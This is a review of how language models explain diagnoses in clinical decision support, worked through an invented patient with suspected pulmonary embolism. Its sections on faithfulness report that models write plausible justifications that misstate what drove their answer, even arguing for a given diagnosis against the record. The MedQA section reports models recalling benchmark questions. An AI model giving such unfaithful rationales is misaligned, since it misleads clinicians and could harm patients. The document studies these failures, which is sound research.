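# Language-model rationales in diagnostic decision support: clinical grounding, faithfulness and adoption

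## Diagnostic decision support and the reasons language models give

Diagnostic decision support is software that helps a clinician work out what is wrong with a patient. It takes in findings such as symptoms, examination results and blood tests, and suggests one or more diagnoses, often with a next test to order. The clinician still makes the diagnosis and is responsible for it. Such software has existed since at least the early 1970s. More recently, developers have begun building it on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and reply in ordinary prose.

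A language model can name a diagnosis and write out reasons for it, called a rationale. A rationale is plausible if it convinces the clinician who reads it, and faithful if it accurately describes what produced the answer. It can be plausible without being faithful. Even a rationale that is both may lack support from the patient's record or medical knowledge, and reading it may not help anyone decide better.

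Suggestions usually come as a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the findings, with the more likely or more dangerous ones near the top. The clinician then shortens the list by asking questions, examining the patient and ordering tests.

### A patient with sudden breathlessness

An invented patient, a 58-year-old woman, comes to an emergency department with sudden breathlessness and chest pain. She had surgery three weeks ago. Her heart rate is 112 beats per minute. Her left calf is swollen and hurts when the doctor presses along the deep veins. She has never had a blood clot, does not have cancer and has not coughed up blood.

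Pulmonary embolism, a clot lodged in the arteries of the lungs, belongs high on her differential diagnosis. BMJ Best Practice's *History and exam* lists two alternatives when an embolism causes angina-like pain: acute coronary syndrome, in which the heart muscle suddenly loses blood supply, and aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. A strained chest muscle is a more ordinary possibility. Pressing on the chest wall will not show whether a strain is the cause, since a fifth of people with an embolism are also tender there.

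Symptoms like hers are common and have many possible causes. Fewer than 10% of patients evaluated for pulmonary embolism have it, according to the American guideline, Creager (2026). Doctors therefore begin by estimating the probability of an embolism, and many use the Wells score, which assigns points to a short list of findings. The version below follows NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for England.

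| Finding | Points | This patient |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of a clot in a deep leg vein (at least swelling, and pain on pressing the deep veins) | 3 | 3 |
| Any other diagnosis is less likely than embolism | 3 | 3 |
| Heart rate above 100 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| More than three days immobile, or surgery in the past four weeks | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Earlier clot in a leg or lung | 1.5 | 0 |
| Coughing up blood | 1 | 0 |
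| Cancer | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 9 |

A total above 4 makes embolism "likely", and the American guideline uses the same points and cut-off. For a patient who scores above 4, NICE advises an immediate CT scan of the lung arteries if possible. At 4 or below, the next step is a blood test for D-dimer, a fragment that clots release as they break down. A score of 9 is therefore a reason to scan her, but it does not establish that she has an embolism.

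Three of her nine points come from the judgement that nothing else explains her condition better. *A comparative analysis of the diagnostic performances of four clinical probability models* warns that this subjective item may make clinicians agree less often on the score. Without those points, she would still have 6, which is above the cutoff. She would also have 6 if her calf were swollen but painless, because swelling alone does not earn the three points for signs of a leg clot. She would drop to 3, and into the "unlikely" group, only if she lost both items.

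### Rule traces and feature scores

Anyone can recalculate a Wells score on paper. Larger programs need another way to show how they reached a result, and early ones printed their rules. The best-known example is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s to identify the bacteria behind severe infections and recommend antibiotics. It used if-then rules that its builders had collected from experts.

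The project's explanation feature grew partly out of debugging. In *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, members of the team recall that Edward Shortliffe added a command to display the rule the program was working on, at first as code. The group then realised that the same rule in English would show a physician why the program was asking its question. Later versions had two commands, WHY and HOW. In a sample session in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the user types WHY. The program answers that it is trying to determine the organism's category. It lists three properties of the organism that it has already established, then prints the rule that if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence", with a weight of 0.8, for one family of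 bacteria. HOW traces an established fact back to the rule that produced it, or to something the user typed earlier.

The great strength of this kind of explanation was that the rule on the screen was the rule the program had run. Its weakness was that the rules did not include medical reasons, so a doctor could see that MYCIN had applied rule 37 without learning why its conclusion follows from its conditions. In a survey by the same group, 200 physicians ranked good explanations as the top requirement for such a program. Yet doctors never used MYCIN in routine care. *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine* offers two possible causes unrelated to explanation: the program was not integrated with other systems, and its knowledge base took a lot of work to maintain.

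Later diagnostic software learned from data. A neural network trained on thousands of scans or records outputs a label and a probability, but it contains no readable rule. Researchers responded with feature-importance scores, which they calculate after the prediction. The review *Artificial intelligence for automated ICD-10 coding* describes the two most familiar methods. LIME fits a simple model that imitates the complicated one near a single case. SHAP uses a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings. It adds the findings one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each finding with its average effect on the output. In practice the software approximates this, because there are usually too many orders to try. For the breathless patient, the result might be a bar chart with a long bar for the calf and a shorter one for the heart rate. A clinician could see which findings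 affected the output, but not how the calf relates to the lungs.

### Reasons in prose

A language model can supply that missing connection. Here is a rationale of the sort such a model might write for this patient, with its sentences numbered:

> (1) The patient has sudden breathlessness and chest pain, a heart rate of 112, and a swollen, tender left calf three weeks after surgery. (2) Recent surgery raises the risk of a clot in the deep veins of the leg, and part of the clot can break off and travel to the lungs. (3) Her Wells score is 9, above the cut-off of 4, so pulmonary embolism is likely and she needs a CT scan of the lung arteries. (4) Acute coronary syndrome and aortic dissection are less likely, because neither would explain the swollen calf.

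A language model's rationale for a diagnosis reads like a note from a competent junior doctor. What a clinician can learn from it about the model depends a good deal on when the model wrote it and what information the model had at the time. Developers use "explanation" for at least three different arrangements.

The model may write the four sentences before it answers. This is called a chain of thought, and Sim and Chen (2025), in *Critique of impure reason*, describe it as breaking a problem into intermediate steps instead of answering directly. At first users had to prompt for it, but developers now train "reasoning models" to do it at length by default. A model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on everything before it, so the sentences of a chain can affect the diagnosis that follows. Kwon, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Clinical Reasoners*,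 express this in symbols, where x is the patient description, r is the rationale and d is the diagnosis. An ordinary classifier predicts d directly from x, using the probability p(d | x). With a chain of thought, the model first draws r from p(r | x) and then d from p(d | x, r).

Kwon and colleagues tested GPT-4 on records from people with Alzheimer's disease, mild cognitive impairment or normal cognition. The model chose the correct label of the three in 68.4% of cases when it saw two worked examples and wrote a rationale before answering. Its best result without rationales was 62.6%, with five examples. This is decent evidence that writing out the steps can improve an answer, but much weaker evidence that the steps describe how the model reached it, because a rationale can be wrong about what produced the answer.

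The model may instead answer first and justify itself afterwards, for instance when a clinician reads "pulmonary embolism" and asks why. In the same notation, the rationale now comes from p(r | x, d), so it cannot have influenced the diagnosis. Kwon and colleagues also produced rationales of this type, by giving GPT-4 the correct diagnosis and asking for the reasoning that leads to it. Two radiologists then rated both types. On cases that the models had diagnosed correctly, the two scored about the same. On cases that every model had got wrong, the justifications written from the correct diagnosis scored lower on all five criteria, which included medical correctness and consistency with the data. The researchers suspect that the information given to GPT-4 in those cases did not point to the official diagnosis, so it had to argue against the evidence. If they are right, a model given an answer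 will justify it whether or not the record supports it, which is worrying because the answer is sometimes wrong.

In the last arrangement, the model gives sources with its answer. The usual technique is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search finds documents relevant to the question, the software adds them to the model's input, and the model answers from them and cites them. For example, iatroX's *What are the current NICE guidelines for the assessment and management*, a page from a British product for clinicians, answers a question about suspected clots in the leg by going through the NICE steps with a reference number after each. Such references let a clinician check general statements, like sentence 2 of the rationale above or the cut-off in sentence 3. They don't help with sentence 1, because no guideline can confirm that this woman's calf is swollen. The clinician has to check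 that in the record or with the patient.

A single product can combine all of these. Its model might search the literature partway through its chain of thought, cite what it found, and then justify the result when a user questions it.

Clinicians may not get to see the model's chain of reasoning. OpenAI tells developers in its guide to reasoning models that it does not expose the raw reasoning but that they can request a summary. Even the summary is sometimes missing. In the forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, the company confirmed that two of its 2025 models, o3 and o3-pro, omitted it under certain conditions, particularly when the request gave the model tools to use. OpenAI had already improved the summaries for the newer GPT-5. A literature search is one such tool, so clinical products built on the older models were among the more likely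 to receive no summary. When there is a summary, the reader cannot check it against the original reasoning.

By contrast, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, write their reasoning chain as plain text before the final answer, as the software developer Armin Ronacher explained in August 2026. A hospital that runs one can store every word. Hospitals also often need models that run on their own machines because patient data generally cannot leave an institution's control, as Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) note in *From Small to Large*. Those models tend to be small. Across six developers, the smaller model scored an average of 8.7 percentage points lower than the larger one on medical exam questions.

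### MedQA

Much of the evidence about medical language models comes from exam questions like these, especially those in MedQA. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) introduced this collection in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, using questions from medical licensing exams and mock exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. English-language MedQA scores nearly always refer to the American part, which has 12,723 questions, including 1,273 in the test set. Each question has four options and one correct answer. In a sample of 100, 98 described a patient and then asked for a judgment such as the most likely diagnosis or the best treatment. One typical question describes a 27-year-old man with pain on urination after unprotected sex on a trip, and the options are chlamydia, lupus, tuberculosis and syphilis.

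Jin and colleagues tested systems that searched medical textbooks and then picked an answer option, an early form of retrieval-augmented generation. The best scored 36.7%, compared with 25% for guessing. The search was the main problem. Two doctors judged that the textbooks held enough evidence for 88% of a sample of questions, but in 68% of cases the top 25 passages contained none of it. The search did especially badly when all the symptoms were common, because each matched a different disease, so a query such as breathlessness and chest pain would have been hard. Search methods have improved a great deal since 2020, but finding the right page for an unspecific complaint is still difficult.

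By November 2026, the best models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested scored 94.7%, against 87% for human experts and a pass mark of 60%. When the researchers removed the answer options from MedQA and two similar question sets, the average accuracy of twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Part of that fall probably comes from questions that depend on the options. One MedQA item describes a man with signs of the nerve disease ALS and asks which of the following is associated with the cause. Without the list, several replies would be defensible, but only one matches the key. Even so, a drop of 31 points suggests that seeing the answer among four candidates helps the models, and clinicians diagnosing a patient have no such list.

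The models may also have memorised the questions, which have been online for years. When shown only the answer options, the strongest models could reconstruct about a quarter of the hidden questions. They may have recalled these questions or guessed them from distinctive options. Models scored an average of 7.4 points higher on the questions they could reconstruct. But for every model, the largest group of questions was those it answered correctly but could not reconstruct, so memorised questions cannot account for most of the score.

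A plainer limitation of MedQA for studying rationales is that its answer key contains only the correct option. Suppose one of its questions described the breathless patient, with pulmonary embolism as the correct option among four. A model that chose embolism would get the mark whether it wrote the four sentences above or gave her age as the reason.

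## What makes a rationale clinically grounded

Marking a model's reasons takes a different standard from an exam's answer key. A rationale is clinically grounded when it meets three conditions:

- Each fact about the patient is in the record.
- Each medical claim rests on a guideline or other accepted knowledge.
- The facts and claims together favour this diagnosis over its rivals.

A rationale can meet two of these requirements and fail the third. A clinician can look up the patient facts and medical claims, but can't look up whether the whole argument favours embolism over a heart attack, because that depends on this patient's combination of findings.

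### The breathless patient's rationale, sentence by sentence

The four-sentence rationale for the breathless patient is grounded, but part of it rests on a judgement that her record cannot settle. Sentence 1 contains only patient facts, all of which are in her record. Sentence 2 contains only general medical claims about surgery, leg clots and how they reach the lungs. Sentence 3 mixes the two. The cut-off and the advice to scan come from NICE, and six of the nine points come from the record. The other three come from the judgement that every other diagnosis is less likely. That judgement depends on sentence 4, where the model compares embolism with the other diagnoses using one finding, the calf. It is a good finding to use, but a patient can have a leg clot and a heart attack in the same week, so it makes the other diagnoses less likely without ruling them out.

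A small change can break each condition. Suppose the model had added that the patient coughed up blood. This symptom counts towards an embolism, so the medical reasoning would be sound, but her record shows that she did not cough up blood. Her Wells score would rise from 9 to 10 and the advice would stay the same, so a clinician who read only the conclusion would not notice the error.

Suppose sentence 3 ended "so she has a pulmonary embolism and does not need a scan". Every patient fact would still be right, but the conclusion would be medically wrong, because even a high score does not replace the scan.

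The last kind of failure is harder to see:

> The patient has sudden breathlessness, chest pain and a heart rate of 112. Pulmonary embolism can cause all three. The most likely diagnosis is therefore pulmonary embolism.

The first two sentences are true, but they would remain true if "acute coronary syndrome" replaced "pulmonary embolism", so they support both diagnoses about equally well. A reader can try this swap on any rationale. In the original version, the swap fails at sentence 4 because acute coronary syndrome would not explain the calf findings.

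Rival diagnoses usually share most of their evidence. *Decisions by Discrimination* (2026) makes this point about medical exam questions and argues that current retrieval systems return broadly relevant passages but miss the few facts that separate the options. A search on the patient's breathlessness and chest pain would find plenty of pages that link both to embolism, and a model could cite them all without distinguishing embolism from its rivals. *MedEinst* (2026), a test of differential diagnosis, includes a prompt for finding the useful facts. The prompt lists the typical symptoms of two diseases and asks for the one phrase in the patient's story, here the swollen, painful calf, that is typical of one disease but not the other.

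Sometimes the finding that would confirm a diagnosis is not yet available. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) takes an example from MedQA, a patient with Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. An X-ray shows a blockage low in the bowel, which fits Hirschsprung disease but also other causes of obstruction. The X-ray is useful mainly because it prompts a biopsy, which finds no nerve cells and confirms the diagnosis. A rationale that cited only the X-ray would contain nothing false, but it would justify only a suspicion of Hirschsprung disease.

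Doctors also make this mistake. According to *Conceptualization of category-oriented likelihood ratio*, the most common reasoning error among medical students and novice physicians is to support a diagnosis with findings that do not distinguish it from others. Psychologists have studied a similar pattern, called pseudodiagnosticity. Participants learn, for instance, that 65% of people with a disease have a certain symptom, and may ask for one more figure. On the classical view, they should ask how common the symptom is in people without the disease, but they ask about a second symptom of the same disease. Crupi and colleagues, whose objection is recounted in *From is to ought, and back*, argued that the classical view misapplies the rules of probability and that the participants' choice may be reasonable. Whether or not they are right, a rationale that covers only how well the findings fit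 its own diagnosis omits how well they fit the alternatives.

Real models break all three conditions, but not equally often. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Explainable Diagnosis*, compared a model's explanations for 100 hospital cases with those of physicians. Each explanation linked one finding to one diagnosis. Their examples come from a man with heart failure:

- One explanation cited his temperature of 98.1°F, which is normal, and went on to discuss fever.
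- Another claimed that reduced pressure in the right atrium is a sign of heart failure, when the pressure should be raised.
- Another went straight from breathlessness on exertion to a specific type of heart failure. The physicians had inferred only that heart failure was possible, since breathlessness does not favour that type over the others.

When the model used an ordinary chain of thought, 1.1% of its explanations contradicted the record and 4.4% contained a medical error. Another 23.8% attached a sound reason to the wrong diagnosis. Fact-checking the explanations would therefore have flagged about 5.5% of them and missed most of the flawed ones.

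### Leaving out the contrary finding

A careful reader can find all of these faults in the text, but cannot find an omission there. Suppose the breathless patient's record also gave her systolic blood pressure as 170 in the right arm and 135 in the left. A difference of more than 20 is a warning sign of aortic dissection, as one of Huang and colleagues' examples notes. The model could still write the same four sentences, and each would pass a check against the record or a guideline. It would still be true that a dissection does not explain the calf findings. But dissection would now be a serious alternative diagnosis, and a clinician who relied on the rationale would not know it.

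To catch this, the clinician has to start from the record and look for findings that the rationale leaves out. An omission matters if the missing finding would move a rival diagnosis up the list. Most omissions are harmless, and a rationale that listed every normal result would be unreadable. The four sentences, for example, leave out three facts that count slightly against embolism: she has never had a clot, does not have cancer and has not coughed up blood.

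Some evidence from human diagnosis suggests that looking for findings that contradict a first diagnosis improves accuracy. *Experts' Failure to Consider the Negative Predictive Power of Symptom Validity Tests* describes an experiment in which researchers steered psychiatrists towards a wrong first diagnosis, depression in a patient who had Alzheimer's disease. The psychiatrists could then ask for more information on twelve items, six supporting each diagnosis. Only 13% of them mostly sought confirmation, and 30% of that group reached the correct diagnosis, compared with 73% of those who mostly sought contrary evidence and 53% of those who sought both. However, the psychiatrists chose their own approach, so the better diagnosticians may simply have been more inclined to doubt themselves.

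### Plausibility, faithfulness and correctness

People easily mistake a plausible rationale for a grounded one. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) notes that an explanation can be plausible without being correct. Nananukul and Kejriwal gave the same exam question to a smaller and a larger model from one developer and got two confident explanations of the same length and form. The explanations differed on one anatomical fact, which decided the answer. The researchers say wrong answers in their study typically followed this pattern, with orderly reasoning that started from a false premise.

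A clinically grounded rationale fits the patient's case and medical knowledge, whether or not it faithfully describes how the model reached its answer. Researchers test faithfulness indirectly, through methods such as ablation, because nobody can observe a model's decision-making directly (*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 2026). In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton (2025) found explanations on medical questions that were misleading about which evidence had influenced the answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) warns that unfaithful explanations can lead to wrong treatment and harm when a doctor accepts them without checking them. The lack of checking matters a lot, because a doctor who does check an unfaithful rationale may find that it is a good argument for the diagnosis.

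Correctness is a property of the diagnosis, and often only a later test can establish it. The table shows four of the many ways the properties can combine for the breathless patient. In the first three rows, the scan later confirms an embolism.

| Case | Example | Grounded | Faithful | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded but unfaithful | The model picks embolism because a referral letter suggested it, then writes the four sentences as its reasons | Yes | No | Yes |
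| Faithful but ungrounded | The model picks acute coronary syndrome because it treats a fast heart rate as ruling out embolism, and writes exactly that | No | Yes | No |
| Right answer, ungrounded reasons | The model picks embolism and cites coughed-up blood that the record rules out | No | Yes or no | Yes |
| Grounded but wrong | The model writes the four sentences, but the scan shows no clot | Yes | Yes or no | No |

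In *EarlyDx*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced rationales like the one in the top row to train a smaller model. They gave a language model each patient's emergency record and confirmed diagnoses, and instructed it to start with findings from the record, use no others, and present each diagnosis as a conclusion. In their sample case, the rationale moves from a head CT scan showing blood around the brain to a diagnosis of subarachnoid haemorrhage. It is well grounded and reads like a deduction, even though the model was given the diagnosis in advance.

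The same project measured how often recorded diagnoses lack support at the time of admission. The researchers had a language model compare 242,729 diagnoses recorded for emergency visits at a Boston hospital with the information available when each patient was admitted. The model rated 32.7% as directly supported, 37.0% as partially supported, for example by a relevant home medication, and 30.4% as unsupported, often because they depended on results that arrived later. A model that named an unsupported diagnosis at admission might be right, but the information available then would not justify it. When four experts re-rated a sample of 1,000 visits, at least three of them agreed with the model's rating in 76% of cases. The experts agreed with each other only moderately, so the line between direct and partial support is partly a matter of opinion.

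Retrieval-augmented generation can also produce right answers on poor grounds. In *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (2025), Mistral Large answered 42 of 104 questions correctly even though the retrieved text was not clinically useful. The answers presumably came from its training. A clinician could not have checked them against that text if the model had cited it.

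Such mismatches may be uncommon when models diagnose whole cases. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) scored both the diagnosis and the reasoning for 3,033 case-model pairs, and the two scores correlated at 0.85. Reasoning scored well if it cited the relevant patient data and closely matched an expert panel's, so the correlation shows that good diagnoses usually came with well-grounded text. A model could write such text after reaching its answer in some other way, so the correlation does not rule out superficial pattern-matching, although the study concludes that it does.

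### Reasons as physicians write them

A stricter comparison with physicians, *DiReCT* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2024), found a much wider gap. Nine physicians annotated 511 hospital notes covering 25 categories of disease. For every step towards the final diagnosis, they marked an evidence span in the note, explained why it mattered and named the diagnosis it supported. They worked from a diagram of the relevant guidelines, which separated findings that justify a suspicion from those that confirm it. This scheme is close to a written specification of grounding, since it requires a link to the record, a link to medical knowledge and a stated conclusion. It does not require an explanation of why that conclusion is more likely than the alternatives.

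GPT-4 Turbo named the correct diagnosis in 61% of cases when it had the guideline knowledge. Its explanation matched the physicians' for an average of 27% of the findings that either cited. With only a list of possible diagnoses to choose from, its accuracy was about the same, at 64%, but the match fell to 7%. Some of the mismatches were probably reasonable arguments that the physicians didn't make, especially since the model no longer had the guidelines they were following.

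Wang and colleagues call this match "faithfulness", as do later papers on the same notes. It measures agreement with doctors but does not test what produced the model's answer.

Hospital notes can be an incomplete standard. In 73 of the 511 notes, the record did not contain enough evidence for the diagnosis the hospital's doctors had made, so the annotators added a plausible finding. On those notes, the addition raised GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy from 33% to 55% when the model had only the outline of the diagnostic steps.

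### Dual-Inf: reasoning back from the diagnosis

Several research groups have built systems to produce better-grounded reasons. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable differential diagnosis with dual-inference large language models*, based their system, Dual-Inf, on the habit of checking an answer by working backwards. Its proposer, recaller and examiner are all language models. The proposer suggests diagnoses from the case and gives reasons for each. The recaller is given only the diagnoses and lists the symptoms and test results that each would normally produce. The examiner compares the proposer's reasons with this list, removes any that conflict with it and adds any that the proposer missed. If a diagnosis still has fewer than three supporting reasons, it goes back to the proposer, for up to five rounds.

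The researchers tested Dual-Inf on 560 short cases from medical textbooks and MedQA, for which physicians had written the differential diagnoses and the reasons. With GPT-4 as the underlying model, it got 53.3% of the diagnoses and 44.6% of the reasons right. The best competing method, which generated five chains of thought and kept the most consistent answers, got 47.2% and 33.4%. In a sample of 100 faulty outputs per method, the number with medical errors fell from 17 to about 8, but the number that missed at least two pieces of evidence fell only from 89 to 76.

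Dual-Inf mainly improves the medical claims, using what the model learned in training. If the model learned something false about embolism, the same error may well appear in both directions. The threshold of three reasons is also a crude way to judge support. For the breathless patient, acute coronary syndrome would just meet it with breathlessness, chest pain and a fast heart rate. That diagnosis belongs on her list, but counting reasons gives each of these findings the same weight as the one in her calf.

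*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* tested a model on questions that required three passages of evidence, but showed it only two at a time. The model usually succeeded only when one particular passage was included, yet its ordinary confidence was similar whichever two it saw.

### ConfiDx: published criteria and missing evidence

*Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used published diagnostic criteria in place of the model's memory. The team collected criteria from professional associations for 18 diseases of the heart, liver and hormonal system, then marked the evidence for each criterion in more than 24,000 hospital notes. Language models did most of the marking, and experts checked the results. In half of the notes, the team deleted some of the evidence, and experts confirmed that the diagnosis had not changed. The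 team used most of the notes to train four open models of 70 billion parameters, called ConfiDx, to give a diagnosis, explain it, judge whether the evidence was sufficient and, if not, explain what was missing.

In one example, a patient's note pointed to acute liver failure but did not meet the diagnostic criterion of having no history of cirrhosis. ConfiDx still rated acute liver failure as more likely, but flagged that the patient might instead have existing cirrhosis that had suddenly worsened. A rationale that listed only the criteria the patient met would have left out this possibility.

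Versions of ConfiDx recognised uncertain cases with an accuracy of 0.80 to 0.90, compared with 0.45 to 0.65 for five large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. The researchers gave the large models the true diagnosis and its criteria, so they only had to judge whether the evidence was sufficient. But the test used only 20 published case reports, and the weakest version of ConfiDx beat the best large model by three reports. The large models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so the comparison doesn't show how current models would perform.

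On the much larger set of hospital notes, ConfiDx caught 59% to 66% of the uncertain cases, while the best of the same open models caught 6% without the training. ConfiDx correctly explained what was missing only 21% to 25% of the time. The accuracy of these explanations matters more to a clinician reading a rationale, because knowing that the evidence is incomplete is of little use without knowing which test to order.

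Of these systems, ConfiDx does the most to tie medical claims to an accepted source, and it is the only one built to report missing information in the patient's record. It does less to rule out competing diagnoses. Criteria are written for one disease at a time, so a patient can meet the criteria for one diagnosis without anyone having shown that another fits worse. The liver case worked because the criteria for acute liver failure happen to exclude the main alternative.

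### SEKAD: a knowledge base learned from records

Writing criteria by hand is slow, and ConfiDx left out diseases without clear criteria. Huang and colleagues tried to collect the medical reasons automatically. Their system, SEKAD, builds a knowledge base from published patient summaries. A language model picks out a finding and a diagnosis from a summary, searches textbooks and research papers for a general statement that connects them, and writes a one-sentence explanation. It then checks the explanation against different sources and drops it if they do not support it.

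In one example, SEKAD considered a 78-year-old man with high blood pressure who felt dizzy. Its first search suggested that his uncontrolled blood pressure was the cause. But he had taken blood pressure medication for years, and a second search found that such drugs can cause dizziness, so SEKAD rejected that explanation. The second search improved the explanations more than the diagnoses. Without it, diagnostic accuracy on the DiReCT notes fell only from 65.3% to 63.9%, while the share of explanations that matched the physicians' fell from 73.1% to 56.8%. That share covers only findings that both the system and the physicians cited.

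Huang and colleagues report that SEKAD raised this share from 64.5% to 76.9%, but the 64.5% came from a different underlying model, GPT-4. With DeepSeek-R1 in both cases, the rise was larger, from 61.5% to 76.9%. When findings cited by only SEKAD or only the physicians also count, SEKAD matched the physicians on 31.6%.

A knowledge base that helps a model find the diagnosis may do little to improve the model's rationale. When the researchers switched to PrimeKG, an existing database of medical relationships, accuracy rose to 69.4%, but the match across all findings fell from 31.2% to 19.8%.

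In the comparison of 100 hospital cases, SEKAD reduced the share of explanations with medical errors from 4.4% to 1.5%, and the share that left out part of the physicians' reasoning from 31.6% to 13.2%. The share that attached sound reasons to the wrong diagnosis fell only slightly, from 23.8% to 20.7%, and the share that contradicted the record stayed at about 1%.

SEKAD compares possible diagnoses while choosing one, but it builds its final explanation only from the knowledge-base entries that matched the chosen diagnosis. In a worked example, a man has tearing chest pain and different blood pressures in his two arms, both of which match the entries for aortic dissection. Chest pain also matches acute coronary syndrome, but his record does not include the distress and sweating that often come with that condition. The clinician sees the evidence for dissection, but not why SEKAD chose dissection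 over acute coronary syndrome or whether anything in the record did not fit.

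## Measuring whether the cited evidence supports the diagnosis

SEKAD's developers could compare its explanations with physicians' reasons because physicians had already marked the relevant passages, called evidence spans, in each hospital note. Researchers use these spans to test whether a model cites the evidence that people would cite and whether that evidence affected the model's answer, and the results of the two tests can differ greatly.

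### Marking and matching evidence spans

*Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical procedure. An annotator with a medical degree opened a patient's discharge summary beside a list of the patient's recorded diagnoses and procedures, and highlighted every word, phrase or sentence that supported each entry. The annotator could use the same passage for several entries.

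Researchers then compare the model's spans with the annotator's. Precision is the share of the model's spans that the annotator also marked, and recall is the share of the annotator's spans that the model found. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high.

Suppose an annotator marks four findings in the breathless patient's record: the breathlessness, the heart rate, the surgery and the swollen, tender calf. A model marks the breathlessness, the surgery and the chest pain. Two of its three spans match the annotator's, so its precision is 0.67, its recall is 0.50 and its F1 is 0.57. The model missed the swollen calf, the finding that best distinguishes embolism from a heart attack, but its F1 would have been the same if it had marked the calf and missed the surgery.

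Strict scoring requires a span to start and end in the same place as the annotator's. A looser version counts matching tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so "swollen calf" gets some credit against "left calf is swollen and tender". The choice matters because people often disagree about where a span starts or ends. When a second annotator marked some of the entries in 13 of the summaries, the F1 between the two annotators was 32% for whole spans and 53% for tokens. In one summary, one annotator marked "rib fractures" and the other "Right-sided rib fractures". In another, both marked "MRSA UTI", but this counted as a mismatch, apparently because one had included the space after it. A model with a whole-span F1 of 30% would therefore match the annotator about as well as a second person did.

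### Removing the evidence

To find out whether a passage affected the model's answer, researchers usually turn to ablation, which means removing the passage and seeing what changes. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the supporting snippets, introduced the two standard measures:

- Comprehensiveness = p(diagnosis | full record) − p(diagnosis | record without the spans)
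- Sufficiency = p(diagnosis | full record) − p(diagnosis | spans alone)

Suppose a model gives the breathless patient a 0.90 probability of embolism and cites the calf, the surgery and the heart rate. The probability is 0.55 when those passages are removed and 0.84 when only they are kept. Comprehensiveness is then 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.84 = 0.06.

A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the model's confidence depended on the cited passages. Despite the name, a low sufficiency score is good because it means the passages were almost enough by themselves to produce that confidence.

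Both scores are easy to misread. A rationale that cited the entire record would have a perfect sufficiency score of 0, and removing it would leave the model nothing to work from, so the scores mean little unless the cited spans are short. Hospital records also repeat findings. If a nurse's note mentions the calf too, deleting the doctor's sentence may barely change the probability, even though the model relied on the finding. Neither score measures whether the cited evidence medically supports the diagnosis. If the model had picked embolism because the referral came from a clot clinic, a rationale that cited the letterhead could score very well.

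The measures also require the model's probability for the diagnosis. A language model computes a probability for every token it could write next, but many commercial models return only the finished text. In the example, embolism would still be the most likely diagnosis at 0.55, so the model would probably name it with or without the cited passages. A researcher who saw only the answers could wrongly conclude that the passages made no difference.

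When a model's probabilities are unavailable, there are workarounds, but none is very good. A researcher can estimate the probability of an answer by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers, but reliably telling 0.90 from 0.84 would take several hundred runs of each version. A researcher can also prompt the model for its probability, but the number it generates may not match the one it computes. Reasoning models are hard to measure even when their probabilities are available. Such a model generates a long argument for embolism before giving it as the diagnosis, so the probability at that point may be close to 1 whatever the record contained.

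Another option is to remove the spans from a large number of records and see how much the model's accuracy falls.

### Rationales for diagnosis codes

Li and colleagues measured whether the cited evidence supported ICD codes, the standard diagnosis and procedure codes that hospitals use for purposes such as billing and auditing. Coding is easier than diagnosis because staff assign the codes from the discharge summary, which often names the disease.

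The annotators marked 5,391 spans in 150 summaries from a Boston hospital, about 36 per summary. An earlier dataset had 14 per summary and usually only one for each code, so a model could lose credit for citing a second valid mention. The annotators found no support for about 8% of the codes, which the researchers mostly attribute to mistakes by the original coders. Some of the annotators' marks also look mistaken. They marked aspirin and clopidogrel as evidence for long-term use of anticoagulants, but these are antiplatelet drugs and have their own codes.

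The study compared rationales from three kinds of source:

- **Entity linking.** An existing dataset links phrases that name a condition to its code, so "T2DM" would be a rationale for type 2 diabetes.
- **Language models.** Versions of Gemini and Llama received a summary and one of its codes, and copied out the passages that supported the code.
- **Attention.** CAML, LAAT and PLM-ICD are neural networks trained to assign codes. For each code, they give every token in the summary a weight, and the most heavily weighted tokens served as the rationale.

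The table shows how closely each type matched the annotators, measured by token F1. The other columns give the share of a coding model's eight top-ranked codes that were correct when the model was given the full summary, the summary without its 200 most heavily weighted tokens, or only those 200 tokens.

| Source of the rationale | Match with annotators | Full summary | Rationale removed | Rationale alone |
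|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 30.1% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 | 27.8% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Entity linking | 6.3% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| LAAT | 5.0% | 69.0% | 18.7% | 60.5% |
| PLM-ICD | 4.3% | 69.8% | 36.3% | 63.1% |
| CAML | 3.1% | 66.1% | 54.8% | 48.4% |

The tokens that PLM-ICD weighted most heavily mattered to its predictions. They made up about 13% of the text but preserved most of the model's accuracy, and removing them cut that accuracy almost in half. Yet they overlapped very little with what the annotators marked. For one patient with an abscess, the researchers found the tokens too scattered and meaningless to display.

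Part of this mismatch comes from the length of the rationales. PLM-ICD's rationales contained so many more tokens than the annotators had marked that they could not have scored above about 13% even if they had included every annotated token. Shorter rationales scored somewhat higher but still matched the annotations poorly. In a separate test on the 50 most common codes, with 50 tokens per rationale, PLM-ICD scored 8.1% and Gemini 29.4%.

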